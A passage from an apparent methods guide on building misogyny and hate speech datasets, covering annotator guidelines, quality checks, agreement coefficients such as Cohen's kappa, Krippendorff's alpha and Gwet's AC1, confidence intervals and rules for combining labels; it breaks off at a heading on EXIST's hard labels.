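The codebook's "neosexism" category mattered more than any of this. Zeinert and colleagues added it before labelling began, to cover the belief that women have already achieved equality and no longer face discrimination. It became the largest category, with 1,300 of about 2,000 misogynistic posts. Without it, the prevalence of misogyny in Bajer would fall from 7% to about 2.4%. With the same error rates, the hypothetical system from the worked example would score a positive-class F1 of 0.52 at 7% prevalence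 and 0.32 at 2.4%.

Sheppard, Richter and colleagues (2024) used descriptive instructions to develop prescriptive ones for *Biasly*, a dataset of film subtitles. Their ten annotators had studied linguistics or gender studies. In the pilot rounds, the annotators said what they found misogynistic without strict instructions, and the team turned their comments into guidelines. One agreed rule was that using a slur is misogynistic but describing one is not. After that, the team did not require consensus. Kappa was only 0.47, even though the annotators could discuss confusing passages online and their labels were therefore not entirely independent.

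*BiaSWE* (Kukk, Petrelli and colleagues, 2025) relied on seven volunteer experts from universities and civil society organisations, who also helped to adapt an existing definition of misogyny to Swedish and to choose the search terms. Two to four of them labelled each of 450 forum posts. They held one workshop on disagreements, after each had labelled up to 50 posts, and did not meet to settle final labels. All the experts who read a post agreed in 346 cases, of which 139 were misogynistic, and at least one expert saw misogyny in 243 posts. The prevalence is therefore 31% if a misogynistic label must be unanimous and 54% if one expert is enough. The experts asked for clearer definitions and more context, since they had seen each post without its thread.

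Deligianni and colleagues took their definition of sexism from psychology. Their guidelines cover hostile sexism, benevolent sexism (the idea that women need men to protect them), and the claims that men and women are already equal and that feminism now oppresses men. Three annotators, two of them student volunteers, went through the guidelines with a researcher and labelled a few test texts. Each then labelled 100 Reddit posts a week for four weeks, without knowing which forum a post came from. Two annotators, assigned by rota, labelled each post. At the end, the group went over the disagreements.

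| Corpus | Annotators | Labels per post | Treatment of disagreements | Kappa for misogyny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest and colleagues | Six, trained and paid | 2–3 | Weekly meetings until consensus | 0.48 |
| Zeinert and colleagues | Seven, employed full time | 2–3, later 15% overlap | Own revision, then weekly meetings | 0.54 |
| Sheppard and colleagues | Ten, from linguistics and gender studies | 3 | Left in the data | 0.47 |
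| Kukk and colleagues | Seven volunteer experts | 2–4 | One workshop, then left in the data | Not given |
| Deligianni and colleagues | Three, two of them volunteers | 2 | One meeting at the end | 0.68 |

The 0.68 is the highest figure here, but it doesn't prove that the psychological guidelines are easier to apply. Deligianni and colleagues excluded the first week, when the annotators were still learning, from the calculation. Their corpus is also 43% misogynistic, compared with 8% for Guest and colleagues, and kappa tends to be lower when one label is rare.

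Language models reproduced the new labels poorly. Deligianni and colleagues gave three open models from 2024 (Llama 3.3, Mistral Large and Qwen2) the matching guidelines for each corpus. The models reached a macro F1 of 0.90 to 0.93 on Guest and colleagues' data, but only 0.57 to 0.60 on the new corpus, where random guessing would score about 0.50. With the older guidelines, they scored lower on the new corpus (0.44 to 0.47) than with no guidelines.

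Deligianni and colleagues attribute this to the models' mainstream concept of misogyny, which includes open hostility but often not subtler forms. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. The posts come from forums that constantly argue about gender, so a post's topic is little help in judging whether it is misogynistic. The models were also given only a short summary of the guidelines, while the annotators had the full document and a meeting. The older labels had been public for years, so the models may have been trained on them. Results for models from 2024 are also weak evidence about newer ones.

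Some dataset builders now use language models instead of human annotators. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) used GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3 to label Facebook comments independently, partly to save money. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that a label is correct than agreement between two people from different backgrounds, because models are trained on much the same text and may make the same mistakes. A system's score on such a dataset measures how closely its labels match those of the two models.

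### Checks during labelling

Dataset builders who never meet their annotators usually catch careless work by hiding test posts with known labels among the rest. Sap and colleagues used three attention checks, and the EDOS organisers screened annotators beforehand.

Randomly chosen test posts can fail to catch careless workers, because abuse is rare. If a builder hides 20 test posts drawn at random from material with 8% abuse, one or two of them will be abusive, so a worker who clicks "not abusive" every time gets about 18 right and passes an 80% threshold. If half of the test posts are abusive, the same worker gets only ten right. Using more test posts also reduces errors in both directions. With ten balanced test posts and a pass mark of eight, someone who guesses passes 5.5% of the time, and a careful worker who gets 90% of posts right fails 7% of the time. With 20 posts and a pass mark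 of 16, these figures drop to 0.6% and 4%.

Hidden tests need questions with a correct answer, so they suit prescriptive guidelines. Under descriptive guidelines, builders should use only test posts that almost everyone would judge alike. Otherwise they will exclude people for their opinions. The same can happen when builders drop annotators who often disagree with the majority. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, compared each annotator with the majority vote in three existing corpora. For the emotion "disgust", 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority. In a corpus of positive and negative texts, Black annotators agreed with the majority less than white annotators did (0.37 against 0.42 on average). An exclusion rule based on agreement would have removed a third of the annotators for "disgust",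 and slightly more Black than white annotators from the other corpus. Builders should at least set the rule before they see any labels, because they could easily raise the agreement figure by dropping dissenters afterwards.

Repeating posts avoids this problem. The builder shows an annotator some of the same posts again after a long enough gap and counts how often the two labels match. An annotator who changes a label was careless or unsure, whatever their opinions, so the check works with both kinds of guidelines.

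Time limits are a less precise check. Deligianni and colleagues' annotators took about three hours for 100 posts, or just under two minutes each. Someone who spends three seconds on one of those posts has not read it, but three seconds may be enough for a short tweet, so a minimum time should depend on the post's length. A maximum time is riskier because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, annotators need time to look things up in the guidelines. The full guidelines for Bajer run to 17 pages.

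Crowd workers can also paste each post into a chatbot and return its answer. Ordinary hidden tests are unlikely to catch this, because a good model labels clear-cut posts correctly and a single click has no writing style to recognise. The indirect signs are unusually high agreement on difficult posts, response times that don't grow with post length, and near-identical explanations from different workers where the task requires them. If three workers use the same chatbot, their measured agreement will be very high even though the corpus in effect has one annotator per post.

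Zeinert and colleagues' annotators worked in a tool that didn't let them copy or export posts. This was a privacy measure, but it also makes it harder to paste posts into a language model. Dataset builders could also include hidden test posts that current models are known to get wrong, and replace them as the models improve.

### Pay and harmful material

Guest and colleagues paid annotators £14 an hour for all work, including training, so nobody lost money by reading the codebook slowly. Workers paid a fixed sum per post earn more per hour by rushing. Pay may also affect who finishes. Chance and colleagues offered a $45 voucher for annotating 100 texts, with several questions about each. Of the 54 people who had filled in the first survey, 21 completed the task, and they may view slurs differently from those who dropped out.

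Abusive material is a burden on the people who label it. Zeinert and colleagues note that professional moderators have developed post-traumatic stress and depression. In one hate speech corpus that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed, 18 annotators produced 86,529 labels, or about 4,800 each. Deligianni and colleagues limited the load to 100 posts a week, held weekly meetings about how the annotators were coping, and reminded them that they could stop at any time. Their rota also gave each annotator only two thirds of the posts.

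These measures mainly protect annotators, but they probably protect the labels too, since an annotator who has grown numb to abuse may stop flagging milder cases. Dataset builders can check for this by tracking the share of posts each annotator flags every week. A fall can also mean that the annotator has learned the guidelines, as with the counter-speech labels of Guest and colleagues, so repeating a few posts from the first week helps to distinguish the two causes.

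### What a dataset paper should disclose

Prabhakaran and colleagues sort published corpora by how much they reveal. Many contain only the final label. Others, such as the corpus of Davidson and colleagues, give the split of votes on each post. A few include every annotator's label under an anonymous number, and fewer still add the annotators' backgrounds. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend publishing both the individual labels and the backgrounds, where the builders can do so responsibly, along with how they recruited, selected and assigned the annotators. The evidence above suggests a somewhat longer list:

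- how many people started, finished and were excluded, and under what rule
- the full instructions, with any changes during the work, and whether they asked for opinions or for the application of a definition
- the amount of training, and whether the agreement figure includes that period
- each annotator's labels from before any discussion, and who had the final say afterwards
- age, gender, ethnicity and, if the builders asked, relevant beliefs
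- pay, hours and the number of posts per person
- any use of language models, by the builders or, as far as they know, by the annotators

Annotators' backgrounds are the hardest item to publish safely. In a team of six or eight, one unusual combination of age and ethnicity can identify someone who has spent months labelling misogynists' posts. Guest and colleagues asked their six annotators for permission to publish theirs, and five agreed. They published totals for the group and did not link them to the annotator numbers in the data. This protects the annotators, but it also prevents anyone from using the data to test whether, say, the women on the team labelled differently from the man.

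## Measuring how far annotators agree

Dataset builders usually report annotator agreement as a single number, such as the kappa of 0.48 that Guest and colleagues gave for misogyny. Several formulas for this number are in common use, and for one corpus described below, two of them give 0.28 and 0.97 for the same labels. Nearly all of the difference comes from how rare the label is.

### Observed agreement

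Observed agreement is the share of pairs of judgements on the same post that match. Three annotators make three pairs per post. In the constructed test set of 1,000 posts, all three pairs match on the 890 posts where the annotators were unanimous, and one of the three matches on each of the 110 contested posts.

observed agreement = (890 + 110 / 3) / 1,000 = 0.927

Some papers, including *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), instead report the share of posts on which all annotators agreed, which is 0.89 here. This share tends to fall with more annotators per post, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who disagrees. It therefore isn't comparable between a corpus with two annotators per post and one with five.

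Both figures look impressive when abuse is rare, even if the annotators are careless. Two people who each flagged a random 9% of posts without reading them would still match on 83.6%, because they would both pass most posts. Chance-corrected coefficients allow for this:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement coefficients are 1 when annotators agree perfectly, 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance, and negative when it is below that level. They differ in how they estimate chance agreement.

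### Five corrections for chance

**Cohen's kappa** compares two annotators who have labelled the same posts. If one flags a share *a* of the posts and the other a share *b*, then

chance agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

In the example, if each annotator flags 9% of posts, chance agreement between any two annotators is 0.836 and kappa is (0.927 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.55. Teams with more than two annotators often average the kappas of all the pairs. Oddly, kappa rises slightly when two annotators flag at different rates. Any two annotators in the example disagree about 73 posts. If one of them had flagged all 73, kappa would be 0.56, although one-sided disagreement suggests that the two understand the task differently.

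**Fleiss' kappa** pools the judgements of all annotators. With *p* as the share of all judgements that are "abusive",

chance agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The example has 70 + 80 + 120 = 270 abusive judgements out of 3,000, so *p* is 0.09 and kappa is again 0.55. The prevalence is slightly lower, at 8%, because it is calculated from majority labels. Different people may label different posts, but the original formula requires the same number of judgements for each post.

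**Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Expected disagreement is how often two judgements would differ if they were drawn at random from the whole corpus. For unordered labels, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa unless the sample is small, and in the example both are 0.552. Alpha's main advantage is that it allows missing judgements. Posts can have different numbers of judgements, and only those with a single judgement are excluded. This suits a corpus like Guest and colleagues', in which some entries have two annotators and others three.

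Alpha also handles ordered labels. Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, asked three annotators per text whether it contained hate speech, and they could answer "yes", "unsure" or "no". Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between "yes" and "no" the same as one between "yes" and "unsure". Alpha can weight each disagreement by the squared distance between the labels, so with evenly spaced labels, "yes" against "no" counts four times as much as "yes" against "unsure". A weighted version of Cohen's kappa can do the same for two annotators.

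**AC1**, by the statistician Kilem Gwet, also uses the pooled share *p*, but with two labels its chance agreement is

chance agreement = 2 × p × (1 − p)

Gwet's AC1 assumes that annotators match by luck only where somebody is guessing, and that a guess between two labels matches half the time. Gwet estimates the share of guesses as 4 × p × (1 − p), where p is one label's share of the annotations. This is 100% when the labels are evenly split and close to zero when one is rare. In the example, chance agreement is therefore only 0.164 and AC1 is 0.91. For more than two labels, chance agreement is the sum of every label's p × (1 − p), divided by the number of labels minus one, as in *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*. AC2 is the version for ordered labels.

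**Free-marginal kappa** sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, regardless of how the annotators labelled the data. It is also called Randolph's kappa or, with two labels, prevalence-adjusted kappa. In the example, it is (0.927 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.85. With two labels, it always equals 2 × observed agreement − 1, so it is just observed agreement on a different scale.

### Why kappa falls when abuse is rare

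Suppose another set of 1,000 posts also has 890 unanimous and 110 contested posts, but half of its posts are abusive. The numbers of posts with 0, 1, 2 and 3 votes for abuse are 445, 55, 55 and 445. Observed agreement is still 0.927, but Fleiss' kappa is 0.85 instead of 0.55.

| Coefficient | Suited to | 9% abusive judgements | 50% abusive judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | Any labels, as a first look | 0.93 | 0.93 |
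| Cohen's kappa | The same two annotators throughout | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Fleiss' kappa | A fixed number of judgements per post | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Missing judgements, ordered labels | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Any number of annotators | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Free-marginal kappa | A fixed number of judgements, unordered labels | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The reason is easier to see if the formula for Fleiss' kappa is rearranged:

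kappa = 1 − observed disagreement / (2 × p × (1 − p))

Kappa is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The observed disagreement is 0.073 in both sets, but the expected disagreement is 0.5 when half of the judgements are "abusive", 0.164 when 9% are, and 0.02 when 1% are. The same observed disagreement therefore lowers kappa by 0.15 in the balanced set and by 0.45 in the set with rare abuse. It would lower kappa to zero if about 4% of judgements were "abusive".

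Feinstein and Cicchetti called this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox in 1990, and the term is still used. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* uses the example of rare diseases to explain it. When a disease is rare, two doctors can agree on nearly every patient and still have a low kappa.

Cohen's kappa can be zero even when two annotators agree on 99% of posts. This happens when one annotator gives every post the same label, because observed agreement and chance agreement then both equal the share of posts to which the other annotator gave that label. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media commentary on the harms of AI, includes cases of this kind. Two annotators checked samples of a system's output, most of which was correct. In some samples one of them chose the dominant label every time, and kappa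 was 0.000.

### Is kappa unfair to rare classes?

Critics of kappa think a coefficient should not fall so far when annotators agree on nearly every item. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* supports this view with diagnoses of personality disorders. For schizoid personality disorder, four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of patients, but one pair had a kappa of 0.565, against an AC1 of 0.757. Gwet argues that this happens because kappa's estimate of chance agreement can approach 1, when it should never exceed 0.5. Some statisticians go further and argue that Cohen's kappa measures association, not agreement.

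Rahman and colleagues report 72% observed agreement for their hate speech corpus, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.16 and an AC1 of 0.58. They point out that kappas from different studies aren't comparable, because the value depends on how often the annotators used each label.

Defenders of kappa reply that agreement about harmless posts is easy and that a corpus of abuse is built for the rare class. AC1 can be very high when the labels for that class are worthless. The two people who flag a random 9% of posts without reading them have a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.80. Similarly, if all 110 contested posts in the example had received one vote for abuse and the other 890 none, no two annotators would have agreed that any post was abusive. Observed agreement would still be 0.927, kappa would be −0.04, and AC1 would be 0.92, slightly higher than before.

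Agreement on the abusive class alone makes the difference visible. It is the share of abusive judgements that a second annotator of the same post would match:

abusive-class agreement = 2 × matching abusive pairs / (2 × matching abusive pairs + mismatched pairs)

In the example, both annotators said "abusive" in 160 pairs (three for each of the 40 unanimous posts and one for each of the 40 posts with two votes), and the annotators disagreed in 220 pairs. Agreement on the abusive class is therefore (2 × 160) / (2 × 160 + 220) = 0.59, so if one annotator flags a post, another will flag it too about three times in five. The same calculation for the harmless class gives 0.96. The formula is the same as for F1, with one annotator treated as the system and the other as the reference. In the case where no two annotators agreed on abuse, the figure is 0.

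With two labels, Fleiss' kappa is this figure, 0.593, corrected for chance. Someone who flags at random would match 9% of abusive judgements, so kappa is (0.593 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09) = 0.55. This supports the defenders, since kappa does measure how well annotators recognise abuse.

Kappa depends on how common abuse is in the dataset as well as on how accurate the annotators are. The next table assumes that each annotator mislabels 4% of abusive posts and 4% of harmless ones, independently of the others. Only the share of posts that are abusive changes from row to row.

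| Truly abusive posts | Observed agreement | Fleiss' kappa | AC1 | Abusive-class agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 24% | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 8% | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.22 |

The annotators are equally skilled in every row, so using kappa to compare two teams or two sets of guidelines on different corpora would be misleading. But the labels do get worse as abuse becomes rarer. Where 1% of posts are abusive, each annotator flags 4.9% of posts, and four out of five flags are mistakes. A low kappa correctly reflects the poor quality of those labels, but AC1 does not. Kappa's defenders therefore have the better argument for abuse corpora, provided that nobody treats kappa as a measure of the annotators' skill.

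### What to report

Both sides can get what they need if a dataset paper publishes:

- the number of posts with each possible split of votes, from which a reader can calculate every coefficient for unordered labels except Cohen's kappa, which also depends on who gave which label
- observed agreement and the share of judgements that were abusive
- Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, with a confidence interval
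- agreement on the abusive class and on the harmless class, separately

AC1 can go beside kappa, but it shouldn't replace it.

*Retweet communities reveal the main sources of hate speech* (Evkoski, Pelicon and colleagues, 2021) is a good model for the last item. Ten trained annotators sorted 60,000 Slovenian tweets into acceptable, inappropriate (vulgar but aimed at nobody), offensive and violent. Agreement between annotators was 0.85 for the acceptable class and 0.75 for the other three combined. Within those three, it was 0.48 for inappropriate tweets, 0.71 for offensive ones and 0.62 for violent ones. The team's classifier labelled about 0.15% of tweets violent, the smallest share of any class, so annotators can agree reasonably well on a very rare label if it is clear enough.

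Readers can often calculate the missing figures themselves. If a paper gives observed agreement and Fleiss' kappa for a yes-or-no label,

2 × p × (1 − p) = (1 − observed agreement) / (1 − kappa)

Assuming that abuse is the minority, the smaller solution for *p* is the share of abusive judgements, and agreement on the abusive class is p + kappa × (1 − p). For Rahman and colleagues, *p* is 21% and agreement on the hateful class is 0.34, which is less encouraging than the AC1 of 0.58.

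The same calculation helps with the Gab Hate Corpus, a set of 27,665 posts labelled by trained undergraduates and taken from the far-right network that also supplied half of EDOS. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu et al., 2024), a survey of cultural bias in hate speech datasets, lists the corpus's Fleiss' kappas beside the prevalence-adjusted ones. The last three columns below are approximate values calculated from those two figures.

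| Label | Fleiss' kappa | Adjusted kappa | Observed agreement | Share of judgements | Agreement on this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrading a group | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 12% | 0.32 |
| Call for violence | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.985 | 1% | 0.29 |
| Vulgar or offensive | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 8% | 0.36 |

The adjusted kappa for calls for violence is 0.97, which means that annotators matched on 98.5% of pairs. Nearly all of those matches were two annotators agreeing that a post did not call for violence. When one annotator did mark a call for violence, another marked it less than a third of the time. By that measure, calls for violence had the lowest agreement of the three labels, although their adjusted kappa is by far the highest.

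Comparing Guest and colleagues with Deligianni and colleagues shows the opposite problem. Their kappas were 0.48 and 0.68, in corpora that were 8% and 43% misogynistic. With those prevalences as rough values for *p*, observed agreement was about 0.92 and 0.84 respectively, so Guest and colleagues' annotators agreed more often despite the lower kappa. But on the misogynistic class, agreement was about 0.52 and 0.82. Part of that gap also comes from the difference in prevalence.

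### The spread of published figures

Tonneau and colleagues collected 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages and list agreement figures ranging from about 0.15 to 100%.

| Posts | Annotators | Published agreement |
|---|---|---|
| English tweets, several hostility labels | Five crowd workers each | alpha 0.153 |
| German newspaper comments | Five crowd workers each | alpha 0.19 |
| German tweets about refugees | Two each | alpha 0.38 |
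| English posts from Twitter and Gab | Three crowd workers each | alpha 0.46 |
| Waseem and Hovy's tweets | The two authors, then an outside annotator | kappa 0.84 |
| HateCheck, sentences written to test classifiers | Ten trained annotators | Fleiss' kappa 0.93 |
| Comments from the Fox News website | Two native speakers | 0.98, coefficient not named |
| French pupils' role-play chats | One expert, with a second for 4 of 19 chats | Cohen's kappa 0.984 |

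The low figures in this list mostly come from crowd workers on natural posts, and the high ones from small teams, invented text or a small checked sample, so the list is not a ranking of annotators. Waseem and Hovy's tweets were 32% abusive, a high enough share to help raise kappa. Agreement also depends on the number of categories. In an Arabic misogyny corpus, alpha was 0.94 for the yes-or-no question and 0.67 for the type of misogyny.

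Three Indonesian corpora in the survey have 100% agreement because their builders threw out every post on which the annotators disagreed. The figure therefore does not show how hard the task was.

Other dataset builders chose coefficients that don't fall when a label is rare. One German corpus has values of Gwet's coefficient between 0.75 and 0.95, which are not comparable with the alpha of 0.19 for the German newspaper comments. Muhammad and colleagues used the free-marginal kappa for all 15 of their African languages and got values from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and Zulu. They attribute some of the highest scores to the selection of posts, since annotators had picked out likely abuse beforehand.

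The label counts allow a rough estimate of Fleiss' kappa from the free-marginal kappa. With three labels, a free-marginal kappa of 0.75 for Twi implies that 83% of annotation pairs matched. But 84% of the Twi tweets were labelled "abusive", so much of that agreement would be expected by chance, and Fleiss' kappa would be about 0.4 to 0.5. The Kinyarwanda labels are much more evenly spread, and Fleiss' kappa would be about 0.8, the same as the published free-marginal kappa. The two languages therefore have similar free-marginal kappas, although Fleiss' kappa would be much lower for Twi.

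### Thresholds for acceptable agreement

Papers often attach a word to their kappa, such as "moderate" or "substantial". The words come from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| up to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch offered no evidence for these boundaries. They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but recommended them as a useful guideline. Fleiss proposed different, equally arbitrary boundaries, calling values above 0.75 excellent and values below 0.40 poor.

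Krippendorff is stricter. He advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800, and to discard anything lower. He does at least give a principle, that the minimum should rise with the harm a wrong conclusion could do, but the two numbers are conventions too. Most abuse corpora would not meet this standard. Of the four misogyny corpora with published kappas built by Guest, Zeinert, Sheppard, Deligianni and their colleagues, only Deligianni's exceeds 0.667, and only slightly.

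Fixed thresholds can't work for a coefficient that depends so much on the labels. In the worked example, kappa is "moderate" and Krippendorff would discard the data, but in the balanced set, which has the same number of contested posts, kappa is "almost perfect" and he would accept the data. The number of labels also affects kappa. Two annotators who each get 85% of posts right have a kappa of 0.49 with two equally common labels and 0.69 with ten.

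Verbal labels for kappa, such as "moderate" and "substantial", fit AC1 even less well because it is on a different scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls applying them to AC1 inappropriate, but researchers still do it. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, agreement between the same pair of clinicians is "moderate" with a kappa of 0.565 and "substantial" with an AC1 of 0.757. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of how people read medical scans, uses a cut-off of 0.80 for "excellent" with both coefficients.

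These coefficients also describe a single judgement, while a reference label usually combines several. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), where people graded answers, alpha was 0.571 for one annotator's grade, below Krippendorff's minimum, but the reliability of the panel's average grade was 0.802. A low alpha may therefore be a reason to hire more annotators instead of discarding the data. Even a high value does not show that labels are correct. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) notes that agreement demonstrates annotators apply a scheme consistently, not that the scheme is valid.

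It makes more sense to compare a kappa with kappas from corpora that have a similar prevalence of abuse and the same number of labels, or with how often annotators agree with themselves when they label the same post again.

### Confidence intervals

Kappa is estimated from a limited number of posts, and when abuse is rare, it depends mostly on the few abusive ones. In the worked example, the 95% confidence interval for a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 runs from 0.48 to 0.62. In the balanced set of the same size, the interval for a kappa of 0.85 runs from 0.83 to 0.88. If the builders had measured agreement on only 200 posts with the same mixture of votes, the interval for 0.55 would run from 0.39 to 0.71, or from "fair" to "substantial".

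Gwet shows in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that the standard formula for the large-sample variance of Fleiss' kappa, which widely used software implements, is invalid for confidence intervals. The formula assumes that there is no agreement beyond chance, so it is suitable only for testing whether kappa differs from zero. In the paper's worked example, it would give an interval of 0.52 to 0.59, half as wide as it should be.

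Bootstrapping avoids the problem and works for every coefficient described here. The builder draws 1,000 posts at random from the 1,000, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The builder then recalculates the coefficient, repeats both steps a few thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the corpus consists of whole threads, the builder should draw threads instead of posts, because posts in the same thread resemble one another.

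*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* gives intervals for its main agreement figures, such as 0.335 to 0.505 around a Fleiss' kappa of 0.421. Papers about abuse typically report kappa to two or three decimal places without an interval. Such intervals normally account only for uncertainty from the choice of posts. With three annotators, the choice of annotators is probably a larger source of uncertainty, which can only be measured by having other people label some of the same posts.

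### Self-agreement

Showing annotators the same post more than once helps catch careless annotators and also measures self-agreement, the share of an annotator's labels that stay the same. Evkoski and colleagues had every tweet labelled twice, about 90% of them by two different people and the rest by the same person.

| | Same annotator twice | Two different annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 5,981 | 53,831 |
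| Labels that match | 88% | 79% |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordered labels | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Agreement on the three unacceptable classes combined | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Agreement on "inappropriate" alone | 0.62 | 0.48 |

Annotators changed their own label 12% of the time and disagreed with a colleague 21% of the time. If their second reading was as independent of the first as a colleague's, individual annotators' inconsistency would account for more than half of the disagreement between them. Only about nine percentage points would come from lasting differences in how they understood the task or what they found offensive. The inconsistency may be larger, because annotators who remember a tweet are likely to repeat their first label.

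An alpha of 0.60 between annotators is too low to accept the labels on Krippendorff's scale. But it looks less poor given that these experienced annotators reached only 0.79 with themselves when they labelled the same tweets twice, just under the 0.800 threshold. The low self-agreement on "inappropriate" suggests that the category is vague, because differences of opinion between people can't explain why one person labels the same tweet differently.

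Checks within a single sitting are weaker. Rahman and colleagues asked their annotators about the parts of their definition (hateful language and a targeted group) and then whether the tweet was hateful overall. The answers were consistent for 94.5% of tweets, and the researchers discarded the other 274. This catches annotators who click without thinking or ignore the definition, but not those who would change their mind a week later.

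Dataset builders should take half of the repeats from posts that the annotator flagged the first time, because an entirely random sample would contain too few abusive posts, as it would for hidden test posts. They should report separately how many of those flags, and how many of the harmless labels, the annotator repeated.

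## Turning several judgements into one reference label

Most scores need one label per post, so after measuring agreement, a corpus builder has to combine the judgements on each post into one. In the constructed test set of 1,000 posts, the choice of rule for combining them affects only the 110 contested posts. But abuse is so rare that the labels on those posts largely determine how much abuse the set contains.

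### Counting votes

Under a majority vote, a post is labelled abusive if more than half of its annotators flagged it. An any-vote rule requires only one flag, and a unanimity rule requires a flag from every annotator. Some dataset builders instead drop posts on which annotators disagreed.

| Rule | Abusive posts | Posts in the set | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any vote | 150 | 1,000 | 15% |
| Majority | 80 | 1,000 | 8% |
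| Unanimity | 40 | 1,000 | 4% |
| Contested posts dropped | 40 | 890 | 4.5% |

The same 3,000 judgements therefore give prevalences that differ almost fourfold. Prevalence also varies in real data, where 31% of Kukk and colleagues' Swedish forum posts are misogynistic if annotators must be unanimous and 54% if one vote is enough.

The any-vote and unanimity rules also depend on how many people read each post. If every annotator independently flags 2% of harmless posts by mistake, 6% of harmless posts get at least one flag from three annotators and 18% get one from ten. A unanimity rule misses more abuse as the panel grows, because a larger panel is more likely to include someone who overlooks it. A majority vote is less affected by panel size, but it needs a rule for ties when the number of annotators is even and a threshold that rises with the size of the panel. The German research institute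 GESIS had at least five people label each of 10,000 tweets and counted a tweet as sexist if three of them agreed, which is not a majority when six or more people labelled the tweet.

Dropping contested posts is the hardest rule to defend for a test set, because it leaves only posts that people found easy to label and so tends to inflate a system's score. The rule makes more sense for training data, where a builder may prefer fewer but cleaner examples.

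### Asking an expert

Expert adjudication, used in EDOS, sends contested posts to one more person, whose decision is final. In the constructed set the expert would read only 110 posts, but their decisions could put the prevalence anywhere from 4% to 15%. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that the expert is often one of the study's authors, as in Waseem and Hovy's corpus, so the labels on the most debatable posts reflect the views of the person who wrote the definition. This is a problem if the aim is to record what readers think, though it is reasonable if the aim is to apply the definition.

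An expert who reviews only contested posts never sees the ones that annotators unanimously mislabelled. Also sending the expert a random sample of unanimous posts would show how common these errors are.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

A majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. They were writing about medical records, in which several observers may record different answers about the same patient. For abuse labels, the method works as follows:

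1. Give each post a provisional probability of being abusive, such as its share of votes for abuse.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and calculate how often each annotator flags abusive posts and how often they flag harmless ones. Calculate the prevalence too.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability for each post, so that votes from reliable annotators count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. Then label a post abusive if its probability is above one half.

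Step 3 multiplies the prevalence by the chance that each annotator would have voted as they did. Suppose that 8% of posts are abusive. Annotator A catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts, while B and C each catch 60% and wrongly flag 10%. For a post that only A flagged, the two possibilities are:

abusive: 0.08 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.0115

harmless: 0.92 × 0.01 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.0075

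If A flags a post and B and C do not, the probability of abuse is 0.0115 / (0.0115 + 0.0075), or 61%, so one vote from A outweighs two from the others. If B and C flag it and A does not, the probability is 24%. A majority vote would give the opposite label in both cases.

If the three annotators are equally reliable, the model can be solved exactly from the vote counts of the constructed set. In the best fit, 9.3% of posts are abusive, and each annotator catches 76% of those and wrongly flags 2.2% of the rest. A post with two votes is then 97% likely to be abusive, and a post with one vote 18% likely. The resulting labels mark the same 80 posts as abusive as a majority vote does. By the model's estimate, though, about 12 of the 70 single-vote posts are abusive and missed by the majority rule, while the other 58 are false alarms that the any-vote rule labels abusive.

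These estimates rely on the assumptions that every post has one true label and that annotators make mistakes independently. Annotators who make the same mistakes agree with one another and so look reliable. The method also needs many posts per annotator. If an annotator reads 60 posts and 8% are abusive, the estimate of how much abuse that annotator catches rests on about five posts.

### How EXIST derives its hard labels

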